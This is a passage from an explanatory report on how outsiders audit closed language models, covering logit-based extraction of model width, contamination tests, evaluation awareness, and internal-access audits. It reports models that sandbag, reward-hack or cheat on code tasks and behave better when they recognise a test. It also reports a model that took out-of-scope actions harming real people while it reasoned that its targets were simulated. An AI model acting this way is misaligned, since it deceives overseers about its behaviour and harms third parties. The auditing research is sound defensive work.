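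Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently measured GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the apparent rank. The measurement alone supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

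A model's logits can also help explain a change in its behaviour. A new system prompt changes the hidden states but not the last layer, so the logits change but remain linear combinations of the columns of the same last-layer weight matrix. Full fine-tuning changes the last layer too, and with it the set of possible combinations. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that if the logits change but this set stays the same, the provider changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

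#### What the width leaves out

Width is only loosely related to the total number of parameters. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, may have far more.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the last layer of ada and babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Narrowing down the coordinates further is possible in principle but quickly becomes impractical as models get wider. In Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Increasing the width from 64, as in their test model, to 4,096 would multiply that time by about 69 billion.

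Nobody has extended the method to deeper layers, and better algorithms may not help. In a toy network, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix of a lower layer without affecting any output. When different networks produce the same scores, an auditor can't tell from the scores which one is running.

#### How providers closed the gap

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google and then OpenAI limited queries that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that from 3 March logit bias still affected which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the reported log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its API was not vulnerable.

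This meant the attack needed more queries, but it was still possible. An attacker could adjust the bias until a token became the model's top choice, which indirectly reveals the token's score. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as before. OpenAI's leading models no longer return log-probabilities while they reason, so the version that needs fewer queries can't be used on them.

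Log-probabilities can also reveal the number format a model uses. In bfloat16, for example, numbers between 8 and 16 must be multiples of 1/16. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so the gaps between them remain multiples of 1/16. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues searched for a shift that would make every value representable in some format. One API call with 20 log-probabilities was enough. They found 32-bit logits in GPT-4 and bfloat16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Knowing the format helps an auditor because coarser formats round more.

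### Model size from facts

A model can store only a limited number of facts per parameter, so researchers can estimate its size from its text outputs alone. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of minor institutions, and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Li then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

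The revised paper estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The range is wide because small differences in score produce large differences in estimated size. The score rises by 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a score that is eight points too high makes the estimate about three times too large. Estimates above a trillion are even less certain, since only two of the open-weight models are that large.

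Li's first version had estimated 9.7 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper, and that at least 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they didn't trust that figure either. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and later replaced the single numbers with ranges.

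Refusals also distort the estimates. Among versions of Claude Opus tested without extended reasoning, the estimated size falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to later versions declining more questions, not to their being smaller. The estimates are therefore rough lower bounds for models that decline many questions, and order-of-magnitude figures for the rest.

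### Whether a model has seen a benchmark

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a way to test for memorised benchmarks without the training data.

Many benchmarks list unrelated questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the list should not give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. But a model that trained on the file several times may have learned which question follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability.

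The auditor divides the benchmark into $r$ blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, the program computes the log-probability of the text in its published order and subtracts the average over many shuffles of the same questions:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \operatorname{mean}\bigl[\log p(\text{shuffled order})\bigr].$$

If the model has not seen the benchmark, these differences should average zero. A one-sided t-test checks whether their average $\bar s$ is too high to be due to chance:

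$$t = \frac{\bar s}{\operatorname{sd}(s)/\sqrt{r}}.$$

With 50 blocks, an average difference of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, $t$ is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003. A simpler test would rank the published order among, say, 100 shuffles of the whole benchmark, but its p-value could not fall below 1 in 101.

To validate the test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus ten benchmarks, each repeated between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

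They then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of memorisation. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, is borderline after so many tests.

A positive result is strong evidence only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU had a natural order, which could cause false alarms. A negative result doesn't rule out that the model saw the questions only once, in another order, or in paraphrase.

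The test also requires the log-probability of text that the auditor supplies. Most APIs that offer log-probabilities return them only for text the model generates. OpenAI's API used to return them for the prompt too, but Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI had removed this option by 2024. The test therefore doesn't work on OpenAI's closed models, even those that still return log-probabilities for their answers.

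#### Tests that use only text

The most common alternative is to give the model the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test gives the wrong result, using seven open-weight models and 60 problems from recent mathematics contests. Most of the models could not have seen any of these problems in training, and none could have seen the 30 from 2026.

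When given the first 60% of each problem, no model reproduced the remainder exactly. A looser criterion, which counts close word overlap as a match, wrongly flagged 2.1% of cases. With the first 80%, the error rates rose to 8.6% for exact matches and 13.1% for close ones. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess from the rest of the problem.

To exclude questions that are simply predictable, Anand gives models from other families the same opening and ignores any question they can also complete. On MATH-500, an older benchmark, this cut the share of flagged questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and left at most 1.6% for models from other families. The remaining 11.4% is good evidence of memorisation, because the other models could also have completed those questions if they were simply predictable.

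The test can also miss memorisation. Two of Anand's models were further trained from Qwen2.5-Math models, which earlier work had heavily flagged for memorisation, yet the two showed almost no recall. They may have lost the ability to recite the questions but kept the benefit of having seen them. The test's error rates could also differ on closed models, because Anand fed in raw text and always took the most likely token, while an auditor of a leading closed model has to send a chat message and usually can't control the sampling.

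Benchmark authors can put a canary, a long random string, in their files to help detect whether a model was trained on them. If a model later produces the string, the benchmark's text must have been in its training data or its current context. *AgentFairBench* (2026) screened 528 pieces of unrelated model output for its canary and found no false matches, which puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on the false-alarm rate if the pieces were independent. But a model can learn from paraphrased questions that never carried the string, so not producing it is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark's content.

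#### Training that hides the evidence

Reasoning models are harder to test for benchmark contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions in six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and checked whether ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. Training on the leaked questions raised the average score by about nine points. The best detector ranked a seen question above an unseen one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

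Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answering practice problems correctly. On average, every detection method became less accurate, even when the practice problems included none of the leaked questions. The model still scored five points higher than one that had never seen the leaked questions. When they instead leaked the questions to a finished reasoning model, most detectors did little better than guessing. Training on the leaked questions had also made the model more confident on similar questions it had not seen, so the leaked and unseen questions looked alike to the detectors.

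These experiments used open-weight models, and some of the detectors rely on log-probabilities, so an outsider testing a closed reasoning model would probably do worse.

### Checking the count of hidden reasoning tokens

Customers pay for reasoning they cannot read. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that OpenAI's hidden reasoning was often more than ten times as long as the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of an OpenAI call with 2,624 reasoning tokens, all billed as output. If the model had used only 2,000, the customer would have overpaid for the reasoning by 31% and had no way to tell.

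*CoIn* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't reveal the whole text. The provider converts each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint, then computes a hash of each fingerprint, which is a short code that is practically impossible to get from different data. It hashes these codes together in pairs until one code remains, forming a hash tree. Once an auditor has that final code, the provider can't change a fingerprint without being caught if the auditor asks to see it. For 2,624 tokens, the auditor can verify any one fingerprint with about 12 other codes.

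The tree shows that the provider committed to 2,624 fingerprints, but a dishonest provider could have added filler, so *CoIn* also checks whether the hidden content is relevant to the answer. In its experiments, the combined system caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. The relevance check gives a weaker guarantee than the hash tree, because a provider could have a cheap model write plausible filler. The system also needs the provider's cooperation and an auditor whom both sides trust.

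Another approach is to estimate how long the reasoning should have been and compare that with the length billed. A single estimate can't be very precise, since reasoning length varies from run to run. If estimates are typically off by 50%, a 10% overcharge can't be detected in one call, but the average over 400 calls has a standard error of only 2.5%. But the estimates must be right on average, and for a closed model the only available counts come from the provider. If the provider has inflated them from the start, an estimator trained on them will include the inflation in its estimates. An open-weight model can provide accurate counts, but its reasoning may be longer or shorter than the closed model's.

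Inflated counts matter less for studying sensitivity to wording than for billing. If a provider adds 10% to every count, the auditor can still see which of two phrasings led to more reasoning.

### What a model says about itself

An auditor can ask a model how large it is or why it gave an answer, but a model can't look up its own parameter count. It answers from its training text, much of which was written before the model existed, and from anything the provider adds later, for example in a system prompt. When ChatGPT names the model in use, as Turley said it would, it is presumably repeating what OpenAI's software supplied, so the answer is only as reliable as the provider.

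Without such information, a model may invent an answer. When Li asked GPT-4o about a Chinese hacking contest in 2024, it correctly indicated that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Li could check those names against public records, but an invented parameter count could sound just as plausible, and outsiders would have no official figure to compare it with.

Asking a model whether it trained on a benchmark is also unreliable. Anand's tests suggest that a model may be unable to reproduce questions that influenced its training, so its denial is weak evidence.

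Stated reasons are easier to test, because they imply what should happen when the input changes. Suppose a model leaves directory listing out of its security advice, and its stated reason is that the question was about attackers. The auditor can remove the word "attacker", ask both versions of the question many times, and compare how often the omission occurs. If the rates are about the same, the explanation is probably wrong. A single answer and its explanation aren't enough to show this, much as Le Merrer and Trédan found with their example of a nightclub bouncer. Summaries of hidden reasoning need the same kind of test, because the auditor can't compare them with the original text.

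## Audits with and without access to model internals

When a model explains why it left directory listing out of its advice, an auditor without the model's weights can test the explanation only by changing the question. An auditor with the weights could also examine the computation that produced the answer. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to an audit. Some have tried to measure it by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it.

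### The case that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for audits. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models had until then relied on queries and limited documentation. Developers choose how much to reveal. In 2021, Google told the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

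Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows a stronger search for failures. Searching with gradients is faster and also turns up different failures, such as those triggered by strings of apparent gibberish that neither a person nor a language model would try. But they concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective attacks.

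An auditor with the weights can also attack the activations directly, by searching for a small shift in the network's intermediate values that leads it to give dangerous advice. Gradient-based search works better on activations than on text because activations vary continuously, while text changes one whole token at a time. Casper and colleagues regard resistance to such attacks as a stronger assurance than resistance to prompts. However, the studies they cite for this used vision models, and a harmful shift may not correspond to any prompt a user could type.

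Another argument for access to internals is that it helps auditors interpret a model's behavior. Suppose the word "attacker" makes a model's server advice shorter. An outside auditor can establish only that the word has this effect, but one with access to the internals could also check whether it strengthens a signal associated with malicious requests, then suppress that signal and see whether the full advice returns. If it does, the auditor can predict that untested words that strengthen the same signal will also shorten the advice.

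Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to users' politics. If a classifier could not tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample answers. But a capable model very probably represents something the user has just told it, so this check will rarely provide such evidence for a current model. Finding the information in the activations also doesn't show that the model uses it.

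Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety measures almost entirely. For a closed model, this matters most if the weights leak or the provider sells fine-tuning, and less for a help desk that will only use the version the provider serves.

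Finally, auditors can use documents about a model's development to decide what to test. If the documents show that the people who rated the model's answers during training were unrepresentative, the auditor knows which biases to test for. The developer's own test results show what it has already tested, and its code can save an auditor weeks of work on a fine-tuning setup. Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

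Casper and colleagues reviewed existing techniques and did not compare auditors, so their paper is good evidence of what each kind of access makes possible, but not of how many more problems an auditor with that access would find.

### The case for starting with queries

A developer can produce very different models from the same training data, training procedure or architecture. Cen and Alur (2024) therefore argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor must at least be able to query the finished model. They compare querying to a crash test, which shows how the car that customers will drive behaves, and access to the weights to inspecting every part of the car as well.

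Queries also have practical advantages. They reveal little about trade secrets, and auditors can use them to test a model in situations that haven't occurred yet. The same test still works if a developer changes the model's architecture, so a regulator can use one procedure for many systems and repeat it cheaply.

Cen and Alur don't claim that queries are always sufficient, since queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. Only in 2019 did the company's data scientists find that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting or drop it.

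Cen and Alur describe the minimum access an audit needs, and Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum isn't enough for a rigorous audit, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They do differ over how often auditors need more. Cen and Alur consider full access to the development process often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems can't be adapted to the details of each. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny. For sensitivity to wording, auditors can use queries to measure the effect that customers experience, and internals are mainly useful for explaining that effect and predicting where else it will occur.

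### Looking for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developer wanted. Some teams had the model's weights, and one had only an API. The team with only an API was the only one that didn't find the objective. This fits the argument for deeper access, but with only one such team, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to limited access and how much to the team's skill.

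In a second game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used models that sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. Sandbagging is hard to detect through queries because the auditor sees only a weak performance, which a weak model would also produce.

Games with human auditors are slow, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent do the auditing. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 behaviours that it rarely admitted to. For instance, one version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praised work only if the user was a researcher at Anthropic.

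The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. In most conditions it also had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool. These are some of the overall results:

| Additional tool | How it works | Runs with a correct guess |
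|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The target continues many raw texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's next message many times | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues answers whose first words the helper has chosen | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of 50 conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
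| Honesty steering | The agent sees answers from a target whose activations have been shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use these methods well, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

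The scores are generous because an auditor who is right about one of ten submitted suspicions still has to work out which one. A company or regulator acting on the result would want far fewer false leads.

The three best tools count as black-box because they don't need access to activations, but ordinary customers of the leading closed models can use only some of them. Text completion and user sampling require control over the raw text that reaches the network, and those models' APIs accept only chat messages. A provider could therefore help auditors considerably, without giving them the weights, by offering a less restricted way to send text.

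#### What the internal tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues tried several tools that use activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can label, such as "AI regulation". The logit lens shows which tokens the model favours partway through its computation. An activation oracle is another language model trained to describe activations in words.

How much these tools helped depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. Some targets learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Among targets given the milder of two kinds of training not to confess, internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% for those trained on conversations. Among targets given the stronger kind, the tools lowered the success rate by an average of between three and four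 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit for any type of target.

The hardest targets were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these targets, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Each tool had 224 runs on them, which gives a standard error of up to about 2.8 points, so even that gain may be due to chance.

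The averages hide some large differences in how well the tools worked on particular targets. On one target that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with assisted text completion. For the targets that praised Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool was useful. But when the agent had one of these targets write users' messages, the messages included claims to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

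Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it well. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating.

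These results measure how well one agent used the tools, not how much information the activations contain. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, or a human specialist, might do better. Real models may also be harder to audit, because narrow fine-tuning of this kind tends to leave simple traces inside a model, while behaviour acquired gradually may not.

Those traces can be very informative with a suitable comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that used only prompts. The comparison requires activations from both versions, which an outside auditor of a closed model doesn't have.

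### When a test looks like a test

Another reason for preferring queries, according to Cen and Alur, is that an AI system's query results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice, whereas a firm's hiring staff can behave better while an auditor watches. That description no longer fits current models well, because they can often recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, and sometimes behave differently in it.

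Outside auditors can vary the input by adding or removing signs that a request is part of a test, then compare the results to see whether those signs change the model's behavior.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) did this with a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, and Claude Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the server question, detecting the change for Fable 5.2 takes about 34 runs of each version of the task, and detecting the change for Fable 5.1 takes about 2,400, so the latter could easily be chance. The findings come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

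Fable 5.2 had also looked unusually honest on the author's wider benchmark, where it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task. An auditor who used only the planted temptations might therefore have overestimated its honesty.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one changed its score substantially, in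 opposite directions.

This seems to conflict with the effect of one added line on Fable 5.2. The models and tasks differed, but the line also described what the benchmark measured, so its effect may have come from suggesting the test's purpose. If so, auditors who vary the cues that a model is being tested should vary "this is a test" and "this is a test of whether you cheat" separately.

#### Models that nearly always consider the possibility

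*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in the institute's tests. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers intend. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those cases, or that it can distinguish tests from real work. If it considered the possibility equally often in ordinary sessions, the thought would not indicate whether it was being tested.

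But if it considers the possibility less often in ordinary use, the test results could be badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases where it suspects a test and 20% of the cases where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's cases, the auditor observes

$$0.96 \times 0.02 + 0.04 \times 0.20 = 2.7\%.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the cases it treats as real and 2% of those it treats as tests. If it treats about 96% of audit cases as tests but only 10% of real ones, the auditor will see misbehaviour 2.7% of the time and users will see it 18.2% of the time. Adding a line to the audit prompts saying that they are tests could lower the observed rate only from 2.7% to 2%, because the model already treats nearly all of them as tests. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't react to being tested.

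Outsiders can instead try to remove the signs that a model is being tested. UK AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they were in a test. The institute also ran tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code through the simulation to see whether models could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Because the tasks matched, models could not recognise the simulation from an implausible task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both how readily four models distinguish tests from deployment and how well they can do it. Auditors need both measurements because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one.

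#### Real targets that a model treated as simulated

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a security exercise that UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

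To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in full simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise auditors to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

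According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved them or they were more aware of being tested. A developer can learn more by suppressing this awareness and rerunning the test, because an improved model should still behave well.

### Suppressing awareness from inside

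Developers can do this with a steering vector. They give the model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, and record the activations at one layer. The difference between the averages gives a direction $v$, which they then subtract from the activations $h$ while the model works on a new task:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v.$$

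The number $\alpha$ controls the strength. Suppose that in a toy network with two activations, prompts that look like tests average (3, 1) and ordinary prompts average (1, 1), so $v$ is the difference, (2, 0). If a new task produces (3, 5), subtracting $v$ once gives (1, 5). The first number now matches the average for ordinary prompts, and the second, which carries other information about the task, is unchanged. If the model behaves worse after this step, awareness of the test was probably improving its behaviour.

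Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that some forms of misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed representations of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An outsider can't repeat this through an API, because computing the vector and subtracting it both require access to the model's activations.

Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested by editing its reasoning. Working with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed statements about being tested from the reasoning of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such statements lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Text that the model didn't write may affect it in other ways, but awareness is the most likely explanation because removal and insertion had opposite effects. Customers of current closed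 models can't run this experiment either, because the APIs withhold the raw reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect its awareness that it is being tested. Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while Anthropic's analysis of its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. Another method, which turns activations into written explanations, found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had not mentioned a test. UK AISI also reports that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

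Apollo Research concludes that external evaluators need a model's raw reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have an equivalent control. The company evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from such access. Its argument is strongest on steering, because a claim that a model stays safe when it doesn't recognise a test is very hard to check without steering.

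### How far to trust what the internals show

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. A detector of awareness, for instance, can raise false alarms, which matter a great deal when real cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If it flags 6.5% of all cases, the true share $r$ satisfies

$$0.9r + 0.05(1-r) = 0.065,$$

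which makes $r$ about 1.8%. These error rates are invented, but they show why a count of flagged cases needs an error rate beside it.

A detector may also respond to something that only accompanies awareness. Prompts that look like tests may be tidier or more dangerous than ordinary ones, and a vector computed from them may partly represent tidiness or danger. Subtracting the vector could then make a model less careful for reasons unrelated to the test. Steering can mislead an audit. In *AuditBench*, targets steered with honesty vectors often gave false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

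Training may also weaken internal evidence. Apollo Research expects activations to be harder to suppress through training than visible outputs. In *AuditBench*, however, internal tools stopped helping once targets had received the stronger training against confessing. This result makes the expectation less certain but doesn't refute it, because the activations may still have contained the evidence and the agent may have failed to use it.

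Developers' own reports can omit the most important measurement, which is how much a model's behaviour changed because it recognised a test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 a high score for evaluation awareness on 43% of its audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how clearly awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made, with 6 or more counting as high. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The result is falsely reassuring if the model refused a dangerous request because it recognised a test, but may be too pessimistic if the model took a risk because it believed nobody could be hurt.

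An auditor who can steer the model could estimate the effect by running the same tasks in three ways: without steering, with the awareness vector subtracted, and with a random vector of the same size subtracted. If behaviour worsens equally with both vectors, general disruption is the likely cause. If it worsens only with the awareness vector, the auditor should repeat the test with vectors from differently written prompts, to check that the effect comes from awareness and not from some other feature of the original prompts.

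## Technical ways to give auditors more than an API

An outside auditor can run such a steering test only with the provider's help, because providers keep weights private to prevent theft, protect trade secrets and limit misuse. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole product. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on BitTorrent after Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Details of the architecture and training could help a competitor build a similar model without copying the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could get help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

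Hurel and colleagues rated types of access against risks like these. They judged permission to change the weights to be the riskiest, and queries and evaluation results the least risky. The ratings are mostly expert judgement, because companies disclose few incidents.

### A less restricted API

The simplest way to give auditors more is an API with fewer restrictions. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each of which includes the one before:

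| Level | Access to the model | Use in a test of wording |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, raw reasoning, a version without safety training, an off switch for safety filters | Shows whether a filter or a refusal caused a difference |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Measures small differences with far fewer calls |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Helps find the worst wording and explain its effect |

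In the invented server example, a safety classifier cut the score of the "attacker" version from 95% to 76%. An auditor with AL1 access could turn the classifier off and see the score return to 95%. If a gap remained, the auditor could repeat the test on a version of the model without safety training to see whether that training was responsible. The auditor could also fine-tune the model briefly on other reworded questions. If that closed the gap, the model probably already had the necessary knowledge.

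The auditor still has to trust the provider to connect them to the right model and keep it unchanged. The provider has to spend staff time and may leak information, since log-probabilities can reveal a model's width.

Parts of AL2 have precedents. Companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, with scores and known weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with the two companies as voluntary.

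Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning as permission to change the weights, so their ratings make this less obvious. But a fine-tuned copy on the provider's servers doesn't have to affect other customers. The main danger is that someone trains away the copy's safety measures and misuses it. The provider can reduce that risk by restricting and monitoring the copy's use.

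The labels are not yet precise enough to replace a list of what the auditor received. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who borrowed the levels, put it in AL2. Readers therefore can't tell from "AL1 access" alone whether the auditor saw the system prompt.

### Running the auditor's code on the provider's machines

An auditor can also study activations without receiving the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor writes a program, the provider runs it on the model, and only the results leave the provider's machines.

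For the server question, the program could suppress the signal for malicious requests, as in the earlier example, and report the effect on the advice. Detailed activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, so the provider may prefer to return one number per prompt instead of thousands.

The auditor has to trust that the provider ran the program on the right model and didn't alter the numbers. If the program also returns the model's answers, the auditor can compare them with answers from the public API and may notice a crude substitution.

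Auditors could also work at the provider's offices. The provider can screen visitors, supervise them and keep their devices off the network, as companies in other industries routinely do. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. Auditors on site would still depend on machines that the provider controls. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026.

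Both arrangements also let the provider see the auditor's questions. Hurel and colleagues recommend that providers log and review evaluation sessions, which protects the model but makes it harder to keep a test secret.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The provider sends in the model's weights, the auditor sends in the questions, and neither sees what the other sent.

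Before sending anything, both sides check what software the enclave is running, a step called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software and signs a report listing the hashes. Both sides supply fresh random numbers for this report, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Each side then compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If the hashes match, it sends its data through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

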